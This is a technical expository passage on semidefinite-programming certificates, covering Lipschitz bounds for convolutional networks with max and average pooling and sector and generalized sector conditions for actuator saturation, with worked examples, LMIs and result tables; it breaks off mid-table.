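The input form is 1 + 1 = 2, but the output form is 2 + 2c. The two channels have their maxima at different positions, so changes that never occurred together in the input occur together in the output. If c is negative, a similar example works with the second channel's maximum falling by 1.

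Ignoring this can produce false certificates. Suppose a network copies a signal t into two channels, t and −t, pools each over a window of two positions and adds the results. It computes

max(t₁, t₂) + max(−t₁, −t₂) = |t₁ − t₂|,

which has Lipschitz constant √2. Now let X have the rows (1 + ε, 1) and (1, 1 + ε), for a small positive ε. This matrix satisfies the condition for the final addition. At each position the input changes by (Δt, −Δt), and the form with X equals only 2ε(Δt)². A program with full weights would therefore certify √(2ε), which can be as small as we like. The best diagonal weights, λ₁ = λ₂ = 2, give a valid bound of 2.

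Average pooling does allow full weights. Its output changes by the average of the vectors Δu[i], and a positive semidefinite quadratic form is convex, so for a window of ℓ entries

Δyᵀ X Δy ≤ (1/ℓ) Σᵢ Δu[i]ᵀ X Δu[i].

The Lipschitz constant for non-overlapping windows is 1/√ℓ, which the layer reaches when all the entries of a window change by the same amount. In the table, (1 + c)/2 is less than half of 2. If the network with channels t and −t used average pooling, its output would always be 0, and the arbitrarily small bound would be correct.

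Average pooling thus has two advantages in these programs. Two average pooling layers with 2×2 windows contribute a factor of 1/4 to the bound, compared with 1 for max pooling. Average pooling also allows X to be a full symmetric matrix, which has 136 independent entries for 16 channels, rather than a diagonal one with 16. Pauli and colleagues interpret X as a record of the worst-case gain and direction of a change, and note that the diagonal form loses the direction.

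### Results on convolutional networks

Pauli and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a one-dimensional convolutional network with max pooling, using ten sets of random weights. LipSDP cannot handle max pooling, so they split the network in two and multiplied the LipSDP bounds of the parts. They chose inputs of length 150 because LipSDP ran out of memory on longer ones. The two methods gave comparable bounds, both clearly better than the product of spectral norms, but LipSDP needed far more computation. On a network without pooling, LipSDP gave tighter bounds for short inputs.

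In their 2024 paper, Pauli and colleagues applied their method, GLipSDP, to trained networks, two of which use max pooling. One is a LeNet-5 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It has two convolutions, each followed by 2×2 max pooling, and three fully connected layers. The other is an 18-layer residual network, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. It has one max-pooling layer near the input and average pooling near the output. The semidefinite programs ran on a notebook with 32 GB of memory.

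| Method | LeNet-5: bound | LeNet-5: time | Residual network: bound | Residual network: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 109.5 | – | 343.1 | – |
| LipSDP on separate parts | 99.8 | 19 s | – | – |
| GLipSDP on separate parts | 107.7 | 114 s | 176.3 | 37 s |
| GLipSDP on the whole network | 82.2 | 108 s | 101.4 | 89 s |

For LeNet-5, the separate GLipSDP calculation divides the network only once, between the last pooling layer and the fully connected layers. This division raises the bound by 31 per cent because the program can no longer match the channel weights on the two sides. LipSDP describes convolutions more tightly than GLipSDP, but requires writing them out as fully connected layers. It gives the better bound when both methods are applied to separate parts. GLipSDP on the whole network gives a better bound still, but takes more than five times as long.

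The residual network shows a larger improvement, but this is weaker evidence about pooling because the separate calculation divides the network into ten parts, and only one division comes directly after the max-pooling layer. Neither paper compares the gain constraint with an exact description of pooling on the same network, so the experiments do not show how much of the remaining looseness comes from pooling.

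*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same conditions to train networks. The user chooses the Lipschitz bound in advance, and a set of formulas turns unconstrained parameters into convolution kernels that automatically satisfy the matrix inequality, so standard gradient methods can train the network. Each layer's formulas also produce the matrix X for the next layer. Average pooling only rescales this matrix, but max pooling needs separate formulas, which the paper derives, to make the matrix diagonal.

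Their pooled network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST and has two convolutions, each with 2×2 average pooling, and two fully connected layers. They did not train a network with max pooling. They compare the pooled network with AOL, a method that rescales the weights so that every layer is 1-Lipschitz. An image counts as certified if it is classified correctly and no change of Euclidean length up to ε can alter its classification.

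| Lipschitz bound | Method | Test accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AOL | 88.7% | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| 1 | LipKernel | 91.7% | 88.0% | 77.3% |
| 2 | AOL | 93.0% | 89.9% | 80.4% |
| 2 | LipKernel | 94.9% | 91.1% | 77.8% |
| 4 | AOL | 95.9% | 92.4% | 76.3% |
| 4 | LipKernel | 97.1% | 93.7% | 75.7% |

LipKernel is more accurate at every bound and certifies more images at the smaller ε, but it has no consistent advantage at the larger ε. An ordinary network reached 99.3 per cent accuracy but had no certified images. Because average pooling leaves X unrestricted, these figures may overstate how well LipKernel performs with max pooling.

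### What the gain bound loses

The gain constraint contains no product of an input change and an output change, so it permits the output to fall when every entry of the window rises, which a maximum cannot do. It also permits the output to change by more than any single entry does.

The window with entries t and −t, where −1 ≤ t ≤ 1, shows the second effect. At t = 0 the output is 0, so for any other t the gain constraint gives

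y² ≤ t² + (−t)² = 2t² ≤ 2.

The resulting bound is √2, although the output max(t, −t) = |t| never exceeds 1, which can be proved with the exact encoding. The Lipschitz bound is too large by the same factor. When a window contains k copies of the same number, the gain bound is √k but the true constant is 1, so the bound for a 3×3 window can be too large by a factor of 3.

In the network that computes |t₁ − t₂|, the gain constraint gives a bound of 2, and no choice of weights improves on this. The exact constraint on differences, (Δy − Δu₁)(Δy − Δu₂) ≤ 0, gives the true value √2 with multiplier 2 in each channel.

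The loss depends on how the entries of a window change together. If the only entry that changes in each window is the largest one, there is no loss. But pooling usually follows a convolution, which computes neighbouring entries from overlapping parts of its input. Suppose the convolution replaces each entry of a long signal with the average of that entry and the one before it, and the next layer pools windows of two. The convolution's Lipschitz constant is close to 1, and its gain approaches this value when the whole signal shifts by a constant. The gain bound for both layers together is therefore about 1. But pooling reduces the length of such a shift because it keeps only half the entries. The worst change for the two layers together affects the last entry of one window and the first entry of the next, and the true constant is √3/2 ≈ 0.87.

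A smoother convolution makes the gain bound looser. If the convolution averages over many more entries than a pooling window contains, the entries in each window are nearly equal, and pooling does little more than keep one in every k entries. The true constant then approaches 1/√k, while the gain bound stays at 1.

Whether this loss matters depends on the margin in the property being proved. For max(t, −t), the gain bound proves y ≤ 1.5 but not y ≤ 1.2. For a classifier with Lipschitz bound L, input changes of length up to m/(√2·L) cannot alter a correct classification, where m is the correct class's lead over the next class. A bound that is too large by a factor of √2 shortens this certified distance by the same factor, so at a given distance only images with a large enough lead remain certified.

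## Saturation described over its whole range

Saturation and the dead zone split a signal into two parts that never have opposite signs. If u is within the limits, dz(u) = 0. Above the upper limit, sat(u) = ū and dz(u) = u − ū are both positive, and below the lower limit both parts are negative. Hence

sat(u) · dz(u) ≥ 0 for every u.

This becomes y(u − y) ≥ 0 with y = sat(u), and d(u − d) ≥ 0 with d = dz(u), so saturation and the dead zone both satisfy the sector [0, 1] condition. These are the same inequality in different variables, so including both in a program adds nothing. *Robust control synthesis for uncertain linear systems with input saturation* (Zhang and Wu, 2026), for example, uses the dead-zone form.

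The sector [0, 1] is the narrowest that holds for all u. The ratio y/u is 1 within the limits and ū/|u| outside them, so it takes every value between 0 and 1 as |u| grows. A sector [a, b] that contains saturation must therefore have a ≤ 0 and b ≥ 1. For the dead zone, the ratio is 1 − y/u, so [0, 1] is again the narrowest sector.

If a quadratic form without linear or constant terms is nonnegative at (u, y), it is also nonnegative at (tu, ty) for every number t. A form that is nonnegative on the graph of saturation is therefore nonnegative on every line that joins the origin to a point of the graph, and these lines fill the sector. Because the S-procedure is lossless for a single constraint, every purely quadratic constraint on saturation is a multiple of y(u − y) ≥ 0 plus a form that is nonnegative everywhere. If all the other terms in a proof are also purely quadratic, the simple sector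 is the best description available.

### Stability from every starting point

A test of global stability is usually a proof of this kind. Suppose a plant has a single state x, and its next state is

x⁺ = 0.9x + sat(−0.5x).

The sector bounds the saturated command between 0 and −0.5x, so x⁺ lies between 0.4x and 0.9x. The state shrinks by at least 10 per cent at each step, whatever the saturation level.

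Now let the plant be unstable without control, with ū = 1:

x⁺ = 1.2x + sat(−0.7x).

The controller works well near zero, where x⁺ = 0.5x. But the sector also contains y = 0, which corresponds to switching the controller off. Any proof based on the sector would therefore also have to cover x⁺ = 1.2x, which diverges.

Better constraints would not help in this case, because the loop is unstable from starting points far from zero. For x > 5, the plant adds 0.2x, which exceeds the largest possible correction of 1. A state starting at 6 moves to 6.2, then 6.44, then about 6.73, while one starting at 4 moves to 3.8, then 3.56, and eventually approaches zero.

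The same reasoning applies to plants with many states. Tabouri, Larsen and Schilling (2026), in *Robust Zonotopic Control*, design one feedback gain K for a family of plants and first model the dead zone in their LMI with the sector [0, 1]. If the dead zone equals the full command Kx, the sector constraint holds with equality and no control reaches the plant. The LMI is therefore feasible only if every plant in the family is stable without control. They note that a bounded input cannot guarantee global exponential stability, and then use a generalized sector condition, which holds only in a region.

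Between these cases are plants that neither grow nor decay on their own, such as x⁺ = x + sat(−0.5x). Here the sector gives

(x⁺)² − x² = 2xy + y² ≤ −3y²,

so the state never grows, but the inequality alone allows y = 0 for ever. To finish the proof, we need the additional fact that saturation returns zero only for a zero command.

### Using the saturation level

The sector does not contain the number ū. The simplest constraint that does is

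ū² − y² ≥ 0,

an instance of the bounded-output constraints that Fazlyab and colleagues list for activation functions. Together with the sector, it limits y to values between 0 and ū when u exceeds ū. The upper edge of this region is now correct, but zero control is still allowed.

The bound cannot help prove global stability, because a positive multiplier on it would make the weighted sum positive at the origin, where every other term is zero. The bound becomes useful when another part of the problem, such as an output property or a bounded set of states, contributes a negative constant.

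To exclude zero control, one needs a bound on the command. If |u| ≤ c for some c > ū, the ratio y/u is at least ū/c, and saturation lies in the sector [ū/c, 1]:

(y − (ū/c)u)(y − u) ≤ 0.

The dead zone then lies in [0, 1 − ū/c]. For ū = 1 and c = 5, the constraints permit these outputs:

| Constraints | u = 0.5 | u = 3 | u = 5 | Area for \|u\| ≤ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector [0, 1] | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 | 25 |
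| Sector [0, 1] and y² ≤ 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 9 |
| Sector [0.2, 1] | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 20 |
| Sector [0.2, 1] and y² ≤ 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Saturation itself | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The narrower sector is valid only while the command stays within c, so the proof must show that it does. In the unstable example, suppose |x| ≤ 4. Then |u| ≤ 2.8, the sector is [1/2.8, 1], and the worst case is x⁺ = (1.2 − 0.7/2.8)x = 0.95x. The state shrinks, so it stays within 4 and the command stays within 2.8. The same argument works for every starting bound below 5 and fails at 5. With one state, the local sector therefore gives exactly the set of starting points from which the loop converges.

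With several states, the region is usually an ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. On this set the largest value of |Kx| is √(KP⁻¹Kᵀ), so the command stays within c if

[ c², K ; Kᵀ, P ] ⪰ 0.

Khalife, Abou Jaoude and colleagues include this LMI as a condition in *Computation of invariant sets for discrete-time uncertain systems*. If a disturbance can directly change the command by up to δ, they replace c with c − δ.

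### Two exact encodings

Clipping a number to [−ū, ū] means finding the nearest point of that interval, so sat(u) minimizes ½(y − u)² subject to −ū ≤ y ≤ ū. The optimality conditions for this small problem introduce a variable for each limit, p for the upper and q for the lower. They are

y = u − p + q, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p(ū − y) = 0, q(y + ū) = 0,

together with −ū ≤ y ≤ ū. If p > 0, the first product forces y = ū, and the second then forces q = 0. It follows that u = ū + p, so the command is above the upper limit, as it should be. The case q > 0 is the mirror image. If both variables are zero, y = u, and the limits on y ensure that this happens only when u needs no clipping. Without those limits, u = y = 3 would satisfy the other conditions even for ū = 1.

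The variables p and q are the positive and negative parts of the dead zone, since dz(u) = p − q. Multiplying by y and using the two product equations gives

y(u − y) = y(p − q) = ū(p + q),

which is the sector inequality with the exact size of the left-hand side.

The other encoding, which Fazlyab and colleagues use for a neural controller's commands, has two ReLU layers, one for each limit. For limits of ±ū the layers compute

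r₁ = max(0, u + ū), r₂ = max(0, 2ū − r₁), y = ū − r₂.

The first ReLU raises any command below −ū to −ū, and the second lowers any command above ū to ū. Each ReLU then receives its usual exact description, with two linear inequalities and one quadratic equation. For ū = 1, both encodings give the right output on all three pieces of the graph:

| u | p | q | u − p + q | p(1 − y) | q(y + 1) | r₁ | r₂ | 1 − r₂ |
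|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The two encodings are closely related. Substituting r₁ = y + ū + p and r₂ = ū − y turns the second ReLU's equation into p(ū − y) = 0 and the first ReLU's into

q(y + ū) + pq = 0.

At a true point both terms are zero, but the ReLU encoding requires only that their sum be zero. This makes no difference in an exact solver but can greatly weaken a semidefinite program. Let ū = 1 and u = y + p − q, and take the four points (y, p, q) = (1, −1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and their negatives. Averaged over these points, both ReLU equations and all four linear inequalities hold, yet y(u − y) is −0.5. The sector inequality therefore cannot be derived from the two-ReLU encoding with any choice of multipliers unless further constraints are added, such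 as bounds on the signals. DeepSDP's constraint linking the slopes of two ReLUs does not help, because the four points also satisfy it on average.

Adding pq = 0 repairs the ReLU encoding. With the optimality conditions the sector follows from constant multipliers, as the calculation above shows.

### Exact constraints without new variables

One can also eliminate p and q. Let

r = ū + y, s = ū − y, d = u − y.

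The distances r and s to the two limits are never negative, and d is the dead zone. It is positive only at the upper limit and negative only at the lower one. So three inequalities hold for every u:

rs ≥ 0, rd ≥ 0, sd ≤ 0.

The first is the bound ū² − y² ≥ 0. At a true point, the products rd and −sd equal 2ūp and 2ūq.

These inequalities describe saturation exactly. If y lies strictly between the limits, r and s are both positive, so d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0, which means y = u. If y = ū, then r = 2ū, and rd ≥ 0 requires u ≥ ū. If y = −ū, then s = 2ū, and sd ≤ 0 requires u ≤ −ū. The ordinary sector inequality is half the sum of rd ≥ 0 and −sd ≥ 0, because r − s = 2y. Adding these two inequalities with equal weights loses the information about which limit is active.

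No other quadratic constraint that holds for all u can add anything. Since r + s = 2ū, we can write any quadratic function of u and y as

Ar² + Bs² + Cd² + 2Drs + 2Erd − 2Fsd.

On each piece of the graph, one of r, s and d is zero. Requiring the function to be nonnegative on all three pieces gives A, B, C ≥ 0 and

D ≥ −√(AB), E ≥ −√(AC), F ≥ −√(BC).

Now subtract the square (√A r − √B s − √C d)². What remains is

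2(D + √(AB))rs + 2(E + √(AC))rd − 2(F + √(BC))sd,

a combination of the three constraints with nonnegative weights. Every valid quadratic constraint on one saturated signal is therefore such a combination plus a square. A proof that uses p and q, or r₁ and r₂, ends in a quadratic inequality in u and y, so for one signal it cannot achieve more than these three constraints can.

A small example shows the gain. Let ū = 1 and 1 ≤ u ≤ 3, so that the true output is always 1. The sector and the bound y² ≤ 1 permit u = 2 and y = 0, and so cannot prove that y is positive. The exact constraints prove y ≥ 0.75, through the identity

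y − 0.75 = ¼(u − 1)(3 − u) + (y − u/2)² + (1 − y)(y − u).

The first term on the right-hand side is nonnegative because of the input bounds, the second is a square, and the third is −sd. The remaining gap of 0.25 comes from the S-procedure, and interval arithmetic closes it immediately.

When the command has a known range, constraints designed for that range can still help. For example, the sector [ū/c, 1] does not follow from the three constraints and c² − u² ≥ 0. The left-hand side of the sector constraint is zero at u = y = 0, so the multiplier of c² − u² would have to be zero. The sector would then hold for every u, which is false.

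### A clipped neural controller

Fazlyab and colleagues used the two-ReLU encoding to check a network trained to imitate model predictive control. A model predictive controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first command of the best plan and then plans again. A network that has learned the resulting commands avoids solving an optimization problem at every step, but it may no longer respect the limits. The plant is

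x⁺ = 1.2 [1, 1; 0, 1] x + [1; 0.5] u,

with both states limited to [−5, 5] and the command to [−1, 1]. The original controller minimizes the sum of the squared states and commands over a finite horizon.

For training, they computed its command at 6,284 random points in a set of states where a controller can keep the system without exceeding the command limits. The network has two inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and one output, followed by the two clipping layers.

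They then looked for an invariant set, which the state never leaves once inside. Their candidates were squares |x|∞ ≤ ε, where |x|∞ is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. For each candidate, they used DeepSDP to enclose all possible next states in a polytope. If this polytope lies inside the square, the square is invariant. The largest square they could certify had ε = 0.65. They also bounded the states reachable in each of the first four steps, starting each calculation from the previous bound.

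This square covers only 1.7 per cent of the area that the state limits allow, but no controller could do much better. At the corner x = (ε, ε), the first state moves to 2.4ε + u. It stays within ε only if u ≤ −1.4ε, and since u cannot go below −1, ε can be at most 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71. The certified square is therefore 91 per cent as wide as the largest possible square. Instability also limits sets of other shapes, because if x₂ exceeds 2.5, even the strongest command cannot stop it from growing.

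The certificate shows that the state stays in the square, and so within its limits, but not that it converges to zero. The experiment does not compare the two-ReLU encoding of the clip with another description, so it cannot show how much the encoding contributed.

### Constraints fitted to an interval

Khalife and colleagues fit constraints to the graph on a chosen interval instead of deriving them by hand. A quadratic function of u and y has six coefficients, for u², y², uy, u, y and 1. They choose the coefficients by solving a convex quadratic program, which requires the function to be at least a small positive margin at sample points on the graph and at most minus that margin at selected points off it. The program allows violations of these requirements but penalizes them, along with large coefficients. They fit each function to a part of the graph, such as the corner where clipping begins,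 and use further samples from the whole interval to discourage violations elsewhere.

The fit proves nothing about points between the samples, so each candidate needs a separate proof. For this, Khalife and colleagues use sum-of-squares certificates. Suppose the inequalities g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₘ ≥ 0 describe one piece of the graph. A candidate q is nonnegative there if one can find polynomials σ₁, …, σₘ, each a sum of squares, such that

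q − σ₁g₁ − … − σₘgₘ

is also a sum of squares. A semidefinite program can search for these polynomials. Unlike the multipliers in the S-procedure, they can vary from point to point.

The local sector for ū = 1 and c = 5 gives a certificate short enough to write out. On the upper piece, y = 1 and 1 ≤ u ≤ 5, and

(y − u/5)(u − y) = ⅕(5 − u)(u − 1) = (5 − u)²/20 · (u − 1) + (u − 1)²/20 · (5 − u).

Here g₁ = u − 1 and g₂ = 5 − u, and their weights are squares. The expression is zero on the middle piece, and the lower piece is the mirror image of the upper one.

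For saturation at ±1 on the interval [−5, 5], Khalife and colleagues fit inequalities to three overlapping parts of the left half of the graph:

- the clipped branch, with u from −5 to −1.2, where the inequality bounds y from above;
- the corner, with u from −1.5 to −0.5, where it also bounds y from above;
- the linear part, with u from −0.8 to 0, where it bounds y from below.

Because sat(−u) = −sat(u), replacing u and y with −u and −y in each inequality gives the constraints for the right half without a separate fit. The numerical coefficients are in the paper's code repository. Khalife and colleagues also checked the inequalities with Frama-C, a program-verification platform, and with the proof assistant Rocq, using exact fractions. This matters because semidefinite solvers round numbers, and a certificate that is correct only up to rounding may not prove the inequality.

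### The car suspension

Khalife and colleagues tested the fitted constraints on a model of an active car suspension that they had analysed in their 2023 paper. The model has a car body of 300 kg, a wheel assembly of 50 kg and four states. The stiffness of one spring is known only to within 20 per cent, and the road height varies by up to 0.3 metres in either direction. In the 2023 paper, a generic nonlinear error in the sector [−0.1, 0.15] affected the command. The new test replaces this error with saturation at 100 newtons.

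The aim is to find the smallest ellipsoid guaranteed to contain the state at all times, for every permitted stiffness and road. The comparison method uses the dead zone with a locally tightened sector. Both sets of constraints go into the same kind of analysis.

| Value of −log det | Fitted constraints | Tightened sector | Ratio of volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid for the augmented state | 30.95 | 41.73 | 219 |
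| Its projection onto the car's four states | 9.71 | 14.60 | 11.5 |

The 2023 paper defines the ellipsoid as the set xᵀXx ≤ 1, whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det X). Minimizing −log det X therefore minimizes the volume, and a difference of D between two values of −log det X corresponds to a volume ratio of exp(D/2).

In the 2023 example, the augmented state contains six additional variables that describe the uncertain stiffness and have no physical meaning in the car. The relevant volume is therefore that of the projection, which the 2023 method minimizes. The tightened sector gives a volume 11.5 times as large, so the axes of the four-dimensional ellipsoid are on average 1.84 times as long.

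Describing the dead zone in one case and saturation in the other does not explain the difference, since a sector for either is equivalent to a sector for the other. But a fitted inequality can have linear and constant terms, so unlike a sector, it can keep the output close to the saturation level when the command is large. In the table for c = 5, adding the bound y² ≤ 1 to the local sector reduces the permitted area from 20 to 4, which suggests how much this can matter. The three exact constraints also limit the output in this way without any fitting, so comparing with them would show whether fitting to an interval gains anything more.

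## Dead-zone conditions that hold in a region

The local sector [ū/c, 1] compares the saturated command only with multiples of the command itself. Research on actuator limits has produced a more flexible comparison. Let w be any second signal that stays within the limits, so that |w| ≤ ū. Then

dz(u)(sat(u) − w) ≥ 0 for every u.

This is the generalized sector condition. Since dz(u) = u − sat(u), it says that sat(u) lies between u and w.

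The proof has three cases:

- If |u| ≤ ū, then dz(u) = 0 and the product is zero.
- If u > ū, then dz(u) is positive, and sat(u) = ū is at least w, so neither factor is negative.
- If u < −ū, then dz(u) is negative, and sat(u) = −ū is at most w, so neither factor is positive.

The proof does not depend on how u is generated, so u may be a linear feedback or the output of a neural network. The bound on w is necessary, because without it the product can be negative. For example, when ū = 1, w = 2 and u = 3, the product is 2 · (1 − 2) = −2.

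Setting w = 0 gives the ordinary sector [0, 1], which holds for every u. Setting w = (ū/c)u gives the local sector, and the requirement |w| ≤ ū becomes |u| ≤ c.

The condition also follows from two of the exact constraints on saturation, rd ≥ 0 and sd ≤ 0, where y = sat(u), r = ū + y, s = ū − y and d = u − y. Expanding both sides confirms that

2ū · d(y − w) = (ū − w) · rd + (ū + w) · (−sd).

The two weights on the right are nonnegative exactly when |w| ≤ ū. If w depends on the plant's state, the weights do too, whereas the S-procedure allows only constant weights. In a stability proof around the origin, constant weights on these two constraints would have to be equal, because otherwise a linear term in d would remain. Equal weights give the ordinary sector condition, so the generalized condition gets its extra strength from the varying weights.

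### Where the condition comes from

The second signal goes back at least to a conference paper by Hu, Lin and Chen (2000), *An analysis and design method for linear systems subject to actuator saturation*. In the journal article of the same title (2002), they use an "auxiliary feedback matrix" to test whether an ellipsoid is contractively invariant, meaning that a quadratic function of the state decreases at every point of the ellipsoid except the origin. They had already written the test as an LMI for discrete-time systems in *Analysis and design for discrete-time linear systems subject to actuator saturation* (2001).

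The sector form comes from work on anti-windup. While an actuator is at its limit, a controller with memory can keep accumulating error, and an anti-windup gain counteracts this by feeding the removed part of the command back to the controller. Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech (2003) studied how to choose this gain in *Anti-windup design with guaranteed regions of stability*. Later papers usually cite the journal version, *Antiwindup design with guaranteed regions of stability* (2005), whose abstract uses the term "modified sector condition" and emphasizes that the resulting tests, unlike earlier ones, are directly LMIs. The proof by cases above follows their discrete-time paper, *Anti-Windup Design with Guaranteed Regions of Stability for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*.

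For one actuator, both lines of work use the fact that sat(u) lies between u and w. For m actuators they differ. One checks all 2ᵐ combinations in which each actuator receives either its uᵢ or its wᵢ. The other uses one sector inequality per actuator, each with its own multiplier. A proof by the sector inequalities also covers all the combinations, so checking the combinations never gives a smaller region. But for ten actuators, checking the combinations takes 1,024 matrix inequalities, while the sector form takes one. The 2011 book by Tarbouriech, Garcia and colleagues, *Stability and Stabilization of Linear Systems with Saturating Actuators*, devotes a chapter to each approach.

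Many later papers take the lemma from this book, but they do not all write it the same way. Mironchenko, Prieur and Wirth (2019), in *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls*, apply it to a heat equation. Seuret and Tarbouriech (2023), in *Robust data-driven control design for linear systems subject to input saturations*, use it to design controllers from measurements. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, start from it in their work on neural networks, and Alves Lima and Tarbouriech (2024), in *Dynamic allocation function design in the presence of magnitude saturating inputs*, use it to divide a command among several actuators. With u = Kx, and x for the state throughout, their versions compare as follows:

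| | Dead zone | Condition | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech | ψ = u − sat(u) | ψ(ψ − Gx) ≤ 0 | (K − G)x |
| Mironchenko and colleagues | φ = sat(u) − u | φ(φ + Cx) ≤ 0 | (K − C)x |
| Seuret and Tarbouriech | φ = sat(u) − u | φ(sat(u) + Gx) ≤ 0 | −Gx |
| La Bella and colleagues | dz(u) = u − sat(u) | dz(u)(sat(u) + Hx) ≥ 0 | −Hx |
| Alves Lima and Tarbouriech | φ = sat(u) − u | φ(φ + Kx + Gx) ≤ 0 | −Gx |

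Substituting the dead zone turns every row into dz(u)(sat(u) − w) ≥ 0. The meaning of G differs between rows, with the ordinary sector corresponding to G = K in the first row but to G = 0 in the third and fifth. Combining the condition from one paper with the bound on w from another would therefore restrict the wrong signal.

### From the condition to an LMI

Consider a plant with one actuator and a given linear controller K,

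x⁺ = Ax + B sat(Kx).

Suppose A + BK is stable, so the state would always converge to zero without saturation. With d = dz(Kx), the loop becomes x⁺ = (A + BK)x − Bd.

Now let w = Hx, where the row vector H is free. The generalized condition holds wherever |Hx| ≤ ū, so the proof must keep the state in that strip. It does so with a quadratic Lyapunov function, V(x) = xᵀPx with P positive definite, which has to decrease at every step. If V decreases throughout the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1, a state that starts there can never leave. The ellipsoid lies in the strip if

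[ P, Hᵀ ; H, ū² ] ⪰ 0.

This is the inclusion condition for the local sector, with H in place of K and ū in place of c.

For the decrease, look for a multiplier τ > 0 such that

V(x) − V(x⁺) − 2τ d(sat(Kx) − Hx) > 0

for all x and d that are not both zero. In the ellipsoid, the term with τ subtracts something nonnegative, so V(x⁺) must be smaller than V(x). Substituting sat(Kx) = Kx − d gives the matrix inequality

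[ P − (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK), (A + BK)ᵀPB − τ(K − H)ᵀ ; ∗, 2τ − BᵀPB ] ≻ 0,

where ∗ is the transpose of the opposite block and ≻ 0 means positive definite.

This inequality contains the product of τ and H, both of which are unknown, so it is not yet an LMI. A change of variables removes the product. Let W = P⁻¹, s = 1/τ and Z = HW. Multiplying by suitable matrices on both sides, and moving the terms with P into an extra block row, gives the equivalent conditions

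[ W, (Z − KW)ᵀ, −W(A + BK)ᵀ ; Z − KW, 2s, sBᵀ ; −(A + BK)W, sB, W ] ≻ 0,

[ W, Zᵀ ; Z, ū² ] ⪰ 0.

Both are linear in W, s and Z, and the solution gives H = ZW⁻¹. Replacing KW with a new unknown Y lets the controller be designed at the same time, because the product (A + BK)W becomes AW + BY, which is still linear.

With several actuators, s becomes a diagonal matrix and each row of H has its own inclusion condition. Mironchenko and colleagues instead bound the length of the whole vector w by the saturation level. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because two signals that are both at the limit ℓ form a vector of length √2 · ℓ, which the bound rules out.

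The LMIs always have a solution when A + BK is stable, because H = K works with an ellipsoid so small that the actuator never saturates inside it. H is left free in order to find a larger ellipsoid.

For one actuator, H can be read as a second linear controller whose output Hx stays within the actuator limits throughout the ellipsoid. The saturated input then lies between Kx and Hx, so x⁺ is a mixture of (A + BK)x and (A + BH)x. Since V is convex, it decreases for every mixture if it decreases for both ends. The S-procedure is exact for a single constraint, so a τ satisfying the matrix inequality exists exactly when V decreases under both K and H.

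So one could also install H in place of K and keep the same certificate. If the only goal is the largest certified ellipsoid and the controller can be chosen freely, the actuator does not need to saturate. The condition is useful because it lets an engineer keep a more aggressive K, chosen for its behaviour near the origin.

### One state

Take x⁺ = 1.2x + sat(−kx) with ū = 1 and k = 1. If the command stays within the limits, x⁺ = 0.2x. Let w = −hx with h > 0. For |x| ≤ 1/h, the saturated command lies between −x and −hx, so

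x⁺ lies between 0.2x and (1.2 − h)x.

The state shrinks if |1.2 − h| < 1, which means 0.2 < h < 2.2. Each such h certifies the interval |x| ≤ 1/h, which grows towards |x| < 5 as h falls towards 0.2. This is the true limit, as it was for k = 0.7, because a state at x = 5 stays there.

| h | Certified interval | Largest possible \|x⁺\|/\|x\| |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \|x\| ≤ 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | \|x\| ≤ 2 | 0.7 |
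| 0.25 | \|x\| ≤ 4 | 0.95 |
| 0.21 | \|x\| ≤ 4.76 | 0.99 |

A larger region comes with a slower guaranteed convergence.

The matrix inequality gives the same answer. For h = 0.25, the ellipsoid |x| ≤ 4 has P = 1/16. With τ = 1.44P, dividing the matrix by P gives a matrix with rows (0.96, 1.28) and (1.28, 1.88). Its diagonal entries are positive and its determinant is about 0.17, so it is positive definite. For general h, a suitable τ exists exactly when 0.2 < h < 2.2.

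### What the free direction adds

With one state, H can only be a multiple of K, so the generalized condition does no better than a local sector. The difference appears with two states. Add a second state that halves at every step and also influences the controller:

x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + sat(−x₁ + 0.8x₂), x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂.

We can compare the conditions by the largest circle around the origin that each can certify. For a circle, V is a multiple of x₁² + x₂². Under a linear map with rows (a, b) and (0, 0.5), where |a| < 1, this V decreases exactly when 0.75(1 − a²) > b². The controller K = (−1, 0.8) gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, which satisfies the inequality because 0.72 > 0.64.

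The local sector requires H = λK, which gives a = 1.2 − λ and b = 0.8λ. The test then requires λ > 0.221. The circle must also lie inside the strip λ|−x₁ + 0.8x₂| ≤ 1, so its radius is at most 1/(λ√1.64). Since λ > 0.221, this limit is less than 3.53.

The second state needs no control, so when H is free, its second entry can be zero. With H = (−h, 0), a = 1.2 − h and b = 0, so any h slightly above 0.2 works, and the strip |x₁| ≤ 1/h contains a circle of radius 1/h. The generalized condition therefore certifies every radius below 5. No larger circle is possible, because a state that starts at (5, 0) stays there. The certified area is twice as large as with the local sector.

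The free H also makes the computation easier. In the local sector, λ multiplies the unknown matrix W, so the problem is an LMI only if one fixes λ first. With a free H, the product Z = HW becomes a single unknown.

Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech compared the two conditions on the same unstable plant, x⁺ = 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 1. Their controller has a state of its own, x_c, which adds up past errors:

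x_c⁺ = x_c − 0.05x, u = sat(x_c − x).

They enlarged the square with corners (±1, ±1) in the plane of x and x_c by a factor β and looked for the anti-windup gain and ellipse that allow the largest β.

| Condition | Anti-windup gain | β |
|---|---|---|
| Local sector | −0.0011 | 1.5729 |
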